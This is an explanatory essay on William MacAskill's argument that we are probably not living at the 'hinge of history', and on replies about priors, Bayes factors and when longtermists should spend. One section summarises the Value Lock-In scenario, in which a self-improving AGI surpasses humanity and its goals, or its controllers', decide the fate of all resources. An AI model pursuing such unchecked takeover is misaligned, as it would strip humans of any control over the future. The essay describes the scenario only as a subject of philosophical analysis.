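# MacAskill on whether we live at the hinge of history: the 2019 post, the Global Priorities Institute paper and his later change of view

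## The question and the main argument of the 2019 post

The hinge of history claim is that we live at the most influential time there has ever been or ever will be. The phrase comes from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, argued in 2019 that the claim is very probably false. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. MacAskill taught at Oxford in 2019 and has since joined the research organisation Forethought. Forethought's page *William MacAskill* lists him as a cofounder of the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford centre that later published his paper on the question.

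Parfit made the claim at least three times in about thirty years. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, traces it to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where Parfit wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". The famous version appeared in *On What Matters* (2011), where he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He gave three reasons: the world had never changed so fast, people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors, and humanity could spread across the galaxy if it survived the next few centuries. He concluded that "what now matters most is that we avoid ending human history", a line quoted in the abstract of MacAskill's paper. In a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015, he went further. He now thought it fairly likely that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings, in which case only we could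 start a civilisation lasting billions of years, and "we could blow it, we could end it". Parfit asserted the claim in passing and never developed it into an argument, apart from one remark in the talk that the danger would ease once people had settled other planets.

MacAskill took up the question because the answer affects when longtermists should spend their money. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future matter most, or very greatly, in deciding what to do. A longtermist can spend money on direct work, such as reducing the risk of extinction now, or invest it, which in MacAskill's usage includes building a movement as well as saving. Waiting looks good by default, because money earning a real return of 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold over 200 years, and a delay that long loses almost none of a future that may last billions of years. Spending now would be better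 only if today's opportunities were unusually good. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, we would have a powerful reason to spend now if we did live at the hinge.

### Two views that would make the claim true

On the Value Lock-In view, a coming technology will let the agents of the time impose their values on the rest of civilisation indefinitely. The usual candidate is advanced AI, and MacAskill associates this version with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this version, researchers build an artificial general intelligence, probably this century. The system improves its own intelligence, gets better at doing so each time, and may surpass all of humanity combined within days or weeks. Its goals, or the goals of whoever controls it, then determine what happens to every resource it can reach in the universe, so one short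 period decides nearly everything that comes after. Those in control could be everyone on Earth or a single dictator.

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas run all through this debate, suggested a more general version to MacAskill: the pivotal time arrives when one generation learns to engineer the motivations of the next, through AI or perhaps through genetic engineering or very good brainwashing. Shulman also supplied an ancestor for the idea. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis pictured a single dominant age that shakes off the influence of its predecessors and binds all its successors. (Lewis put that age, for the sake of the picture, in the hundredth century A.D.)

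The Time of Perils view takes its name from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in 1994 imagined intelligent creatures on many planets discovering science, acquiring the means to destroy themselves, and either learning restraint or perishing. On this view, humanity's time of perils began with nuclear weapons and will get worse as synthetic biology makes it possible to design new pathogens. It will end within a few centuries, when people are wise enough to handle their technology safely or live on enough planets that no single disaster could kill everyone.

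A high risk of extinction this century is not enough to make this the hinge of history. If the risk is going to rise further, some later century may matter more than ours. If it stays high for good, the future is probably short. At a steady 10% a century, civilisation can expect to last about ten more centuries, so getting it through one of them gains far less than the billions of years that made extinction look so terrible. And if nobody can lower the risk, it gives no one a reason to act. So the Time of Perils view supports the hinge claim only if extra effort would reduce the risk by an unusually large amount, perhaps because so few people are working on it. Someone can therefore doubt that we live at the hinge and still think the risk of extinction this century is high.

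### What "more influential" means

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 3 September 2019, MacAskill defined the importance of a time in terms an altruist could act on. One time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist living at the first than to one living at the second, provided the recipient uses it for direct work and does not invest it. In a footnote, he suggested one megajoule of usable stored energy as the unit, which could be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

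The definition measures how much one person can do with slightly more resources, not how much happens in a period. The 20th century may have been more important overall than the 17th, but a lone altruist might have had more influence in the 17th because it had about a fifth as many people.

How influential a time is also depends on what people know. Hunter-gatherers may have been able to speed up technological progress far more than anyone can now, but they had no way to find out that innovation was a good way to help people in the distant future. MacAskill points out that before the 17th century nobody had the concept of expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. We might likewise be living through a transformative moment that we could in principle steer, but be so bad at forecasting, or so wrong about what is valuable, that wiser people would do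 more good with our money later. By the post's definition, ours would then not be an exceptionally influential time.

MacAskill soon came to think he had made the word cover too much. In the podcast interview *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris 2020), he distinguished a moment that settles most of how the future will go from the moment when a longtermist's marginal resources do the most good. The post had treated these as one idea. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, gave an example in which only the first description applies. If a random number generator were about to determine the whole future and nobody could stop it, that century would settle everything, but an altruist could do nothing to change the outcome.

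### The base-rate argument

The post makes three arguments against the claim. The first and longest is about base rates, and most of the later dispute concerned it. The other two start from the growth of knowledge over time and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation.

It needs a few terms from probability theory. A prior is the probability you give to a claim before weighing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability you give it afterwards. The Bayes factor measures the evidence itself: it is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects them most simply in odds, where a probability of 1 in 10 is odds of 1 to 9:

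posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

To set the prior, MacAskill assumed civilisation could last at most a trillion years, roughly until natural star formation ends, and gave it a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. A trillion years is ten billion centuries, so the expected number of centuries to come is at least 0.01% of ten billion, or one million. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1 in 1,000,000.

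MacAskill thought this prior was too low because it treated early and late centuries alike. With each century that passes, fewer people remain in the future to be helped or harmed, so the last century is much less likely than the first to be the most influential. He therefore considered only the first tenth of civilisation's history, which raised the prior to 1 in 100,000. He called the estimate very rough. Readers criticised it immediately, and in March 2020 he added a note saying that he had stated the prior wrongly.

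The lowest credence that MacAskill called significant was 1 in 10. To get there (odds of 1 to 9) from prior odds of 1 to 99,999, someone would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 11,000, which MacAskill rounds to 10,000 in the post. Reaching 30% would require a Bayes factor of about 43,000.

For comparison, MacAskill put the Bayes factor of a randomised controlled trial with a p-value of 0.05 at around 3. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the treatment does nothing, and 0.05 is the usual threshold for publishing a discovery.) *Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar figure, between 2.5 and 3.4 under reasonable assumptions, and suggests that many scientists would guess the evidence is stronger. It would take nine independent trials of this strength, all pointing the same way, to raise a probability from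 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Picking one special century out of a hundred thousand is like the problem in genetics, where prior odds are also very low and where, the paper notes, researchers moved to a threshold of 0.00000005.

The two views, by contrast, rest on informal arguments about events that have not happened yet. MacAskill objected that nobody has data on these events, that the arguments mostly do not extrapolate a trend or rely on a well-understood mechanism, and that few outside critics had examined the arguments closely. He could not see why such arguments should carry much more weight than one good trial, let alone some 3,000 times as much.

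### Why the claim is "fishy"

MacAskill himself raised an obvious objection to this argument: people overcome tiny priors all the time. When you deal out a well-shuffled pack of cards, the sequence on the table had a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet you rightly believe your eyes.

But if the cards come out in perfect order, two to ace, suit by suit, the sensible conclusion is that nobody shuffled the pack. Although a shuffle is as likely to produce that sequence as any other, perfect order has an alternative explanation that a jumbled sequence lacks, one that is not wildly improbable and would make the result likely. Even if only one pack in a million goes unshuffled, and all of those are in perfect order, that explanation is still about 10^62 times more likely than chance.

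MacAskill calls results like the ordered pack of cards "fishy", and he thinks the hinge claim is fishy too. Bad reasoning could easily give people the impression that they live at the most influential time ever, so anyone who has that impression should first suspect the reasoning behind it. We would have no particular reason for suspicion if we had worked out that ours was the 1,047th most influential century.

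The strength of this argument depends on how well people judge whether their own time is unusually influential, and MacAskill gave three reasons to think they judge it badly. The first is salience. Current events are vivid, while future technologies are unknown and we take past upheavals for granted. The second is confirmation bias, and he counted himself among those prone to it. People who want the world to take extinction more seriously have a motive to find the risk high, and they tend to collect arguments for what they already believe. The third is the track record. People have raised alarms that now look overblown about nuclear power, trains, bicycles, genetically modified crops and the horse manure of carriage traffic.

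The track record is the weakest of these. MacAskill acknowledged in a footnote that the examples are anecdotes, and because all of them are overreactions, they don't show how often people have missed a real danger. He also said that he disliked using bias to dismiss an argument outright, and wanted it instead to make people slower to move away from their prior.

MacAskill thought that strong enough evidence could overcome a low prior. He told Wiblin that being president of the United States with a finished AGI ready for instructions would be extremely strong evidence, but he argued that nobody had evidence like that.

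### Counting the false alarms

To quantify this suspicion, MacAskill assumed that people at the real hinge would certainly see what looked like strong evidence of it, and that people at other times would see such evidence 1% of the time. That amounts to one century in the past 10,000 years. He thought this was conservative, given the candidates: the lifetimes of Moses, Buddha, Christ and Mohammed, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution, and the two world wars.

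Suppose that one of 100,000 centuries is the hinge. The people of that century see the signs, and so do the people of about 1,000 others. Someone who sees the signs therefore has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of living at the hinge. The Bayes factor is 100, which counts as "decisive" on conventional scales, but the claim that they live at the hinge is still very improbable.

| Bayes factor | What it corresponds to | Posterior from 1 in 1,000,000 | Posterior from 1 in 100,000 |
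|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One trial with p = 0.05 | about 1 in 333,000 | about 1 in 33,000 |
| 100 | False alarms in 1% of centuries | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | Roughly what a posterior of 1 in 10 requires | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 11 |

This calculation is easier to argue with than the comparison to clinical trials, because it shows what a believer has to deny. To reach a probability of 1 in 10 from the more generous prior, false alarms would have to occur in fewer than one century in 11,000. A believer might say they are that rare, since a preacher of the Reformation had nothing like a specific technology that could fix values forever. That is a fair reply, because the 1% is a single rate for all strong-seeming evidence, and the estimate changes a good deal if today's evidence is of a different kind. But the believer then has to show that it is different, using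 the same judgement that the card example puts in doubt.

Claiming only that ours is among the ten most influential centuries does not help much either. The prior probability of that is ten times higher, at 1 in 10,000, but raising it to 1 in 10 still takes a Bayes factor of about 1,100.

In a footnote, MacAskill put his own posterior for the claim between 0.1% and 1%. He moved up from his prior mostly because we live early in history, economic growth is unusually fast, and humanity is still on one planet, where it can easily cooperate and easily die out. Getting from a prior of 1 in 100,000 to the top of his range takes a Bayes factor of about 1,000, ten times what the false-alarm calculation in the main text allows. He said the interval felt "very made-up and very unstable".

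MacAskill believed that other longtermists in effective altruism generally gave the claim a probability above 10%, with "time" meaning a century, and his impression was that many of those he knew would say more than 30%. He had no survey data. If he was right, their estimates were between 10 and 300 times his, and he assumed the difference came from how convincing people found the Value Lock-In and Time of Perils views. But Toby Ord, a fellow philosopher at Oxford, commented on the post that he disagreed most with MacAskill's prior.

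## How the starting probability was disputed and rebuilt

In the comments under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Ord agreed with MacAskill that no available evidence could meet the post's standard, but he disputed the standard, which came almost entirely from the prior. He argued that another reasonable prior would put the chance of a pivotal event this century at 5% or 2.5%, thousands of times higher than MacAskill's figure.

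### A prior that declines with time

MacAskill had spread the probability evenly over a fixed stretch of centuries, so he had to choose where the stretch ended. Ord thought that the probability should fall along any range that has no natural end. He also had a reason specific to this question, which was that extinction or a permanent lock-in of values can happen only once. If the risk is the same in every century reached without such an event, the event is less likely to fall in a later century, because it is more likely to have happened already.

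Nobody knows what the risk per century is. Laplace's rule of succession deals with this by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the outset. If the risk per period is p, the chance of n quiet periods in a row is (1 − p)^n. Weight each possible p by that figure, take the average, and the chance of the event in the next period comes out as

1 / (n + 2)

Ord preferred the Jeffreys prior, which puts more of the initial weight near 0 and near 1, because he thought extreme risks likelier than middling ones. It gives a lower figure:

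1 / (2n + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If no such event has happened in that time, the chance of one this century is about 1 in 2,000 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,000 by the Jeffreys prior. Both are well above the post's figure of 1 in 100,000.

Ord then measured history in lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people ever born are alive now, so the coming century counts for about a twentieth of human history instead of a two-thousandth. Setting n to about 20 gives his 5% and 2.5%. He dropped the small constants, which come from dividing time into separate periods. Starting from 5%, even evidence as weak as one clinical trial, with its Bayes factor of 3, would raise the probability to nearly 14%.

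### MacAskill's replies

MacAskill agreed that there was a strong case for counting people instead of centuries and was sympathetic to the idea that people who live early in history are more likely to be influential. But he still found the hinge claim extraordinary, because it implied that almost everything about the fate of the universe gets decided at one point, roughly now, and that hardly anyone outside a small group has noticed. If some choice of prior made all that look ordinary, he wrote, "I feel like a rabbit is being pulled out of a hat."

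MacAskill's main reply was that he and Ord were assigning probabilities to different propositions. Ord's prior is for a lock-in or an extinction happening this century, while MacAskill's is for our being the most influential people ever. A lock-in that nobody could affect would not make us the most influential. Another commenter illustrated the difference by comparing the first year in which anyone was called Steve with the year that had the most Steves. We would expect firsts to cluster early in history, but we have no such reason to expect records to.

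MacAskill then tried Laplace's rule on his own proposition and found that it gave strange results. The first person ever to live would have to give a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions more were coming. The probabilities also fail to add up. Suppose there will only ever be three people. The first has a 1/2 chance of being the most influential, the second has 1/3 if the first was not, and the third has 1/4 if neither was:

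1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 = 3/4

But one of the three has to be the most influential, so the total should be 1. The missing quarter is the chance that the event never happens. Including that chance makes sense when estimating whether a lock-in will occur, but not when estimating which of the three is most influential, so this objection restates the earlier point about different propositions in numerical form.

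MacAskill's other two objections also apply to Ord's own proposition. First, the probability depends on when you start counting. Starting from the first civilisations, about 100 centuries ago, raises Laplace's figure from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 100, and MacAskill listed starting points from the origin of mammals to the dawn of the information age. Second, the rule gives a lock-in of Kantian values the same probability as a lock-in of fascist values, or of any values at all. When the probabilities of enough specific lock-ins are added up, some lock-in this century becomes nearly certain. He was less confident of this objection than of the others.

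### What Ord defended and what he gave up

Ord answered that he would use the rule only where the population over time is radically uncertain, or where an event at one time prevents the same event later. He would not use it for being the strongest person when the total population is known. He accepted that a vague starting point was a problem, but a smaller one if you count lives, because populations were so low for so long. He suggested dealing with the multiplying hypotheses by first estimating how long it would take for each kind of event to have an even chance of happening, then using Laplace's rule only to update that estimate as time passes without the event.

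He also explained that the 5% and 2.5% figures were illustrative, and that his main point was only that the prior should decline over time. If it does, he wrote, neither MacAskill's conclusion nor its opposite follows from the prior alone, because the result depends on how fast the prior declines.

Ord's strongest objection was that MacAskill's method "proves too much". If humanity were going to end next century, it would be no surprise if that century or this one were the most influential. So a tiny prior on this being the most influential century implies a tiny chance of extinction or lock-in soon, and looking at the evidence hardly raises that chance. It seemed wrong to Ord that a philosopher could rule out a catastrophe that way. The low prior also rested on an assumption about how long civilisation might last, but a 0.01% chance of surviving a trillion years is compatible with a 50%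 chance of extinction in the next century. Ord didn't think the objection was decisive, but MacAskill later changed the argument in a way that avoids it.

When asked how likely it was, on his prior, that the most influential century was already in the past, Ord replied, "Quite high." He added that if you think it has not happened yet, "this is a problem for my prior that Will's doesn't have". Laplace's rule, applied by century, gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without the event. Ord thought this counted against the prior but didn't quite rule it out.

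The problem is much smaller on the clock Ord recommended, as the same formulas show when n is 20.

| How the past is counted | Prior | Chance of the event this century | Chance of no event until now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 centuries | Laplace | 1 in 2,002 | 1 in 2,001 |
| 2,000 centuries | Jeffreys | 1 in 4,002 | about 1 in 79 |
| 20 equal shares of lives | Laplace | 1 in 22 | 1 in 21 |
| 20 equal shares of lives | Jeffreys | 1 in 42 | about 1 in 8 |

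The last column matters because Ord had said that even a reader unsure which prior to use should end up with a substantial probability, as long as Ord's prior got a fair share of the weight. A commenter replied that 2,000 centuries without the event are evidence against that prior and should reduce its share. Ord conceded that this might "lessen or eliminate the effect". Suppose Laplace's rule and a rival prior each start with half the weight, and the rival treats such events as so rare that their absence so far is unsurprising. The chance of the event this century then drops to about 1 in 4 million if we count in centuries, or about 1 in 480 (0.2%) if we count in lives. The 0.2% figure is far below 5% but still 200 times the post's higher prior.

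### Kiely's objection and the March 2020 edit

William Kiely, another commenter, found a plainer mistake. MacAskill had calculated that the expected number of future centuries was one million, and so set the prior at 1 in 1,000,000. But he had also allowed that civilisation might last ten billion centuries. If each of those has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being the most influential, the probabilities add up to 10,000 instead of 1.

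Kiely proposed taking each possible lifespan separately. If civilisation ends this century, then this century is certainly the most influential of those still to come. If it ends next century, the chance is 1/2, then 1/3, and so on:

prior = Σ (1/k) × P(civilisation ends in the kth century from now)

In his main example, the risk of extinction is 1% per century for up to 1,000 centuries. The sum begins 1% + 0.99%/2 + 0.98%/3 and comes to about 4.65%. Civilisation in this model lasts about 100 centuries on average, so MacAskill's method would have given 1%. The two results differ because short futures raise the average of 1/k far more than they lower the average of k, where k is the number of centuries civilisation lasts.

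Another of Kiely's examples makes the error obvious. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction this century, and otherwise civilisation lasts exactly 1,000 centuries. Kiely's method gives a starting probability of 10.09%. MacAskill's gives about 0.11%, or 1.1% after restricting it to the first tenth of history, even though there is a 10% chance that there will be no later century that could be more influential than this one.

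MacAskill replied, "I think I messed up this bit." He said he should have averaged the values of 1/n, and accepted that this makes the answer depend mostly on worlds with few people. But he argued that being the most influential person matters much less in a small world than in a huge one, so a longtermist should assume a huge future and ask how often anyone in it is the most influential.

Kiely objected that this discards worlds that matter. A civilisation may die out soon because its altruists saved their money instead of dealing with a danger they could have overcome. Its future could have been enormous, and their choice made it short.

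MacAskill's note of March 2020 partly addressed this. He now set the prior at 1/n, conditional on civilisation lasting n centuries, and restricted the discussion to the joint claim that ours is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead. He reasoned that people who hold the Value Lock-In and Time of Perils views think this joint claim is probably true if we act wisely. The change also removed the implication that extinction soon is almost impossible, because a world that ends this century now counts neither for nor against the claim.

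### People instead of centuries

In the paper, MacAskill compared the influence of individual people. A subsistence farmer in the Central African Republic lives at the same time as a philanthropist in California but cannot take the same opportunities, so neither can decide what to do from the century alone. The new version of the claim, which he called HH, is that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. "Among the very most" is vague, and he suggested reading it as the top million.

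The prior comes from the self-sampling assumption, the rule that within each possible world you should start by treating yourself as a random member of its population. If a world contains n people, your chance of being among the m most influential is m/n, just as a random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland. Because the rule applies within each world, it doesn't determine how likely each world is. Researchers disagree about whether your own existence is evidence for a world with a large population. MacAskill thinks it is, but the argument doesn't depend on this because HH already specifies a vast future.

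To estimate n, he started with a billion people per century on an Earth that stays habitable for a billion years, which gives ten thousand trillion people. Settling 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way at the same density brings the total to a trillion trillion. The chance of being in the top million is then one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. For a more cautious figure, he assumed only a hundred trillion people, a hundredth of his estimate for Earth alone, and got 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million, compared with 10,000 in the post.

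### Whether Ord's prior was a red herring

MacAskill addressed Ord's proposal in a footnote rather than in the main text. He called it "a red herring" and said that the reasons for thinking early people more influential should count as evidence rather than be built into the fundamental prior. He also repeated the technical objections from the thread: the proposal depends on the reference class, gives inconsistent probabilities to several hypotheses at once, implies that the most influential people were probably in the past, and treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful".

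That does rule out 5% as a prior for HH. Another commenter had already shown this by pointing out that Ord's prior makes high influence fairly likely only because it makes a short future fairly likely, and that it still gives just a one in a million chance of living in the first millionth of all human lives. Ord replied that larger futures are less probable but proportionally larger, so the expected number of future people is still enormous (in fact infinite). He thought this was enough to save the case for work on existential risk, but it concerns how much is at stake and doesn't make HH more probable.

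MacAskill does not answer Ord's weaker point in the footnote, that a prior which declines over time may be far from astronomically small for people as early as us. He instead counts earliness as evidence after setting the prior. In the thread he had said he would understand if someone preferred to call it part of the prior, and in principle the order does not affect the final probability.

The choice of starting point does affect how strong the evidence about AI looks, though. In the paper, MacAskill compares the arguments for the Value Lock-In and Time of Perils views with a required factor of 10 million and finds that they fall hopelessly short. He allows only afterwards that the small size of today's civilisation should cause "a major update", and that rapid growth is a stronger argument still. If those facts raise the probability from 1 in 100 million to 0.1%, the bottom of the range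 he gave in 2019, they increase it by a factor of 100,000. The arguments about AI and engineered pathogens then need to increase it by a further factor of about 100 to reach 1 in 10. That is still a lot to ask of informal arguments, but it is far less than 10 million, and Ord was right that the choice of starting point had hidden this.

### Earliness as the real surprise

Two months after the paper appeared, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris took up the dispute in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (2020). He first quantified the objection that the original argument proves too much. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years and every century is equally dangerous, the risk of extinction per century is about one in a billion. Even if nearly all centuries were perfectly safe, only about one in a million could carry a risk as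 high as 0.1%. He acknowledged that the edited post and the paper avoid this objection, but thought his other objections still held.

The most important of them is that most of the "fishiness" comes from the belief that we are early, which MacAskill already accepts. Shlegeris assumed that about a tenth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today. Being in the most influential century is then only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people in a civilisation of trillions upon trillions. Anyone who demands incredible evidence for the hinge claim should therefore demand almost as much for the belief that we are early. The fishiness argument suggests that we aren't early, and that either the future is short or we live in a simulation. It gives little reason to think that people who really are early lack influence.

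This seems right about the size of the prior, but it isn't enough to establish HH. The factor of ten depends on the assumption that the most influential century falls within the first 100 billion lives. In the paper, MacAskill replies to similar arguments by saying that they make the next few thousand years look special, but not the present in particular.

Shlegeris also turned the argument against saving money for later, the policy that people often drew from it. If money can grow exponentially for centuries, then people who invest early have far more power over the future than almost anyone who comes later, which is as suspicious a coincidence as the hinge claim. MacAskill's definition excludes investment, so HH could be false even if early investors had this power. But a general distrust of claims that we are in an exceptional position would count against saving as much as against spending.

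Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, accepted that the claim faces a burden of proof and tried to measure it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) put the chance that this is the most important century, in one sense or another, at 15–30%. If civilisation lasts billions of years, a random century has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of being the most important. He wrote that this low prior came close to capturing his biggest hesitation.

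He then added what we know about our position, before considering anything specific to AI. People have gone from the first civilisations to computers and space probes in about 10,000 years. He therefore thought it reasonable to expect a stable galaxy-wide civilisation to get started within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10% chance of starting within the next 100. Either way, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for its launch. That is roughly a hundredth of his own estimate, and MacAskill's argument has a gap of about the same size after accounting for earliness.

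To help close it, Karnofsky cited an Open Philanthropy report that extends the kind of reasoning behind Laplace's rule to AI. The report estimates the chance of artificial general intelligence using only how long people have tried to build it, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. With 1956 as the start date, its best guess was a 20% chance by 2100, within a range of 5% to 35%. The choice of start date, which had troubled MacAskill, matters less than you might expect. Even if the attempt began with civilisation itself, a large part of all the research and computing devoted to it falls in the coming decades, much as a large part of all human lives falls in the present on Ord's clock.

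These are only the probabilities that the technology arrives, and it could arrive without making this century the hinge. Karnofsky estimated a two-thirds chance of transformative AI this century, at least a 50% chance that humans would then soon stop being the main force in world events, and at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could build a civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying the minimum values gives about 17%. Replacing his two-thirds with the report's 20% gives 5%.

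## Whether influence rises or falls over time

MacAskill intended his second argument, which he calls inductive, to hold whatever prior you start from. It projects the past trend in influence forward. If influence had been falling for centuries, altruists would have a reason to spend now, before it fell further. MacAskill thinks it has been rising, mostly because people know more than they used to. He argues that knowledge will keep growing, so future people will make better use of the same resources than we can, and we should pass ours on to them.

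### The person living in 1600

MacAskill considers a well-educated European in 1600 who has resources to give away. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he guessed that most longtermists he knew would want this person to pass the resources on to us. In the paper, he gives three reasons for this, from least to most important. First, people could do little about the long run, since nobody knew about asteroid impacts or could have stopped one. Second, the science was so poor that educated people believed witches could summon storms and piles of straw generated mice. Third, people accepted slavery, celebrated torture and thought women and other races inferior, so their idea of doing good would have differed radically from ours.

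He illustrates the general point with an example in which a good decision about a unit of resources produces 1 unit of value and a bad one produces nothing. If you have a 60% chance of deciding well and someone later has an 80% chance, the expected values are 0.6 and 0.8. Passing the resources on therefore produces more expected value as long as less than a quarter of them is lost on the way.

MacAskill thinks we are still very ignorant. Population ethics, which asks how to value lives that may or may not come into existence, became a serious field only after *Reasons and Persons* appeared in 1984. Nobody has a good theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value, or knows how large a disaster civilisation could recover from. This is a reason to wait, but not forever, because learning will eventually slow down and each generation of delay leaves less future to improve.

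This argument depends most on moral progress, which is also the easiest part to doubt. MacAskill acknowledged in the post that this part depends on what morality is. If there are moral truths to discover, later people will probably know more of them. But if values are only what a person happens to care about, a Victorian had little reason to leave money to us, though they might have had reason to endow a foundation run on Victorian principles. Ben Snodin, in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, is sympathetic to the idea that there are only moral fashions, and that recent societies look better to us because they think more like us.

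### Shulman's case for earlier times

In a comment on the 2019 post, Carl Shulman disputed MacAskill's claim that even someone in 1990 lived before people became aware of risks from AI. Shulman pointed out that Alan Turing, John von Neumann, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky had discussed such possibilities from the founding of the field, and that people in the early 20th century already feared engineered plagues. He thought a movement trying to list the ways humanity could die out would have found both dangers and could have worked on them. Other commenters added examples, including the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists seriously discussed engineered pathogens, and a 1910 Jack London story about genocide by germ warfare.

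His larger objection was about crowding. Influence, as MacAskill defined it, is what one extra unit of resources can do, and the first units spent on a problem usually do the most. Eradicating smallpox brought far higher returns than today's global health programmes, which work in a more crowded field. Founding a field such as AI safety or population ethics does more good per person than making it 1% larger later. Shulman compared this to finance, where an asset offers unusually high returns only until investors agree that it does. Knowledge therefore affects influence in two opposite ways. It helps an altruist choose well, but as it spreads, other people take the best opportunities. If everyone had the right values and knew how to act on them, extra longtermist money would be "gilding the lily".

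Shulman agreed that the person in 1600 should have invested most of the money, at first in building a movement, but thought some should have been spent directly on the growth of science and the Enlightenment. MacAskill doubted that anyone in 1600 could have known this was a good way to influence the long run. Shulman answered that Baconian science was then the philosophy of a narrow circle, as longtermism is today. The comparison is awkward because no longtermists existed in 1600. You have to imagine some, and the result depends on how much modern knowledge you give them.

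Two more factors suggest that earlier times are more influential. As civilisation grows, any unit of resources becomes a smaller share of the whole. Ord also points out that an early extinction or lock-in pre-empts any later one. If the chance of either is 1 in 1,000 each year, one of them will almost certainly have happened within a million years, leaving very little for people in later eras to decide. But an era also needs a real opportunity for lock-in and some longtermists to take it, so the Stone Age isn't automatically the most influential. Given these considerations, Shulman found it quite plausible that 1960 was "a much better time for a marginal altruist" to reduce long-run risks directly.

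If Shulman is right, influence has already stopped rising and begun to fall. But he noted that it might be falling more slowly than investments grow, so the decline alone wouldn't settle whether to spend now.

### What MacAskill conceded

MacAskill replied that his claim about AI was "at least too strong, and probably just wrong". He still wasn't sure that he would have picked AI in the 1950s. In the late 1980s the Foresight Institute, a group of idealistic futurists, had focused on nanotechnology. He called population and pre-emption powerful considerations that he should have included. He also liked an argument missing from the post, that when very few people care about the distant future, each of them can do an unusual amount.

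MacAskill resisted the claim that a far-future era with billions of times more people could not be the most influential. He argued that a unit of resources does more good when opportunities and knowledge are greater, and less when there are more people, more spending by others and a higher chance of pre-emption. A small population doesn't help if its members have no idea how to steer the long run. We might, he suggested, be no better at this than "a dart-throwing chimp", and stay that way until we have computers the size of solar systems. The most influential people would then live in an enormous civilisation, because they would be the first to know what to do. Shulman answered that he had been talking about expected influence, and that a random lottery ticket isn't a candidate for the best investment just because it may turn out to be worth millions.

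The inductive argument is strongest if our current attempts to help are little better than chance. In the 60% and 80% example, knowledge can't help very much, because even someone who always decides well does only two-thirds more good than we do, while a thousandfold increase in population could shrink each unit's share a thousandfold. But the example assumes that bad decisions do neither good nor harm. If they instead do as much harm as good decisions do good, someone who is right 51% of the time has an expected value of 0.02, and someone who is right 80% of the time has 0.6, thirty times as much.

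The paper includes MacAskill's concession about AI. He writes that risks from new technology "were knowable" in 1920 and 1970, cites Turing and Good, and admits that the comparison with those dates is less clear-cut than the one with 1600. He still thinks we are better placed, partly because scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s and because we have learned more recently from the success of deep learning what AI safety work should look like. On smallpox, he agrees that eradication was enormously cost-effective but doubts that donors could have known this in advance. He does not name Shulman in either passage, but he thanks him among the people who most influenced the paper. The link to Shulman's comment is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one for AI given what MacAskill had said in the thread.

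The paper addresses pre-emption in a footnote. It uses Philip Trammell's model of when to give, in which the good done at a given time depends on the amount spent, how fast returns diminish, and a scale factor, which MacAskill identifies with influentialness. He accounts for the annual risk of extinction or lock-in in the model's discount rate, the rate at which it marks down later benefits. He had made nearly the same comparison when replying to Shulman. Snodin found this treatment odd because the paper barely uses Trammell's model elsewhere.

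A comparison of how influential different times are can legitimately leave out the risk that a catastrophe comes first, but doing so makes the hinge of history claim (HH) a poorer guide to action. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at about one in six. If every century were that dangerous, waiting 1,000 years would mean an 84% chance that a catastrophe came first. Spending now could then be right even if HH were false.

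### The simulation argument

In the post's third argument, MacAskill supposes that our descendants may run simulations of their past. Scholars study the industrial revolution far more than 4th-century Indonesia, and people running simulations would probably prefer pivotal periods too. So seeming to live at the most influential time is a reason to take more seriously the possibility that you live in a simulation. Preventing extinction matters much less in a simulation, because the simulation will probably be short anyway and its makers can start another. Signs that you live at the hinge are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for the claim that matters, which is that you live at the hinge and outside a simulation. MacAskill preferred a more ordinary explanation, that some of the arguments for the hinge are not very strong.

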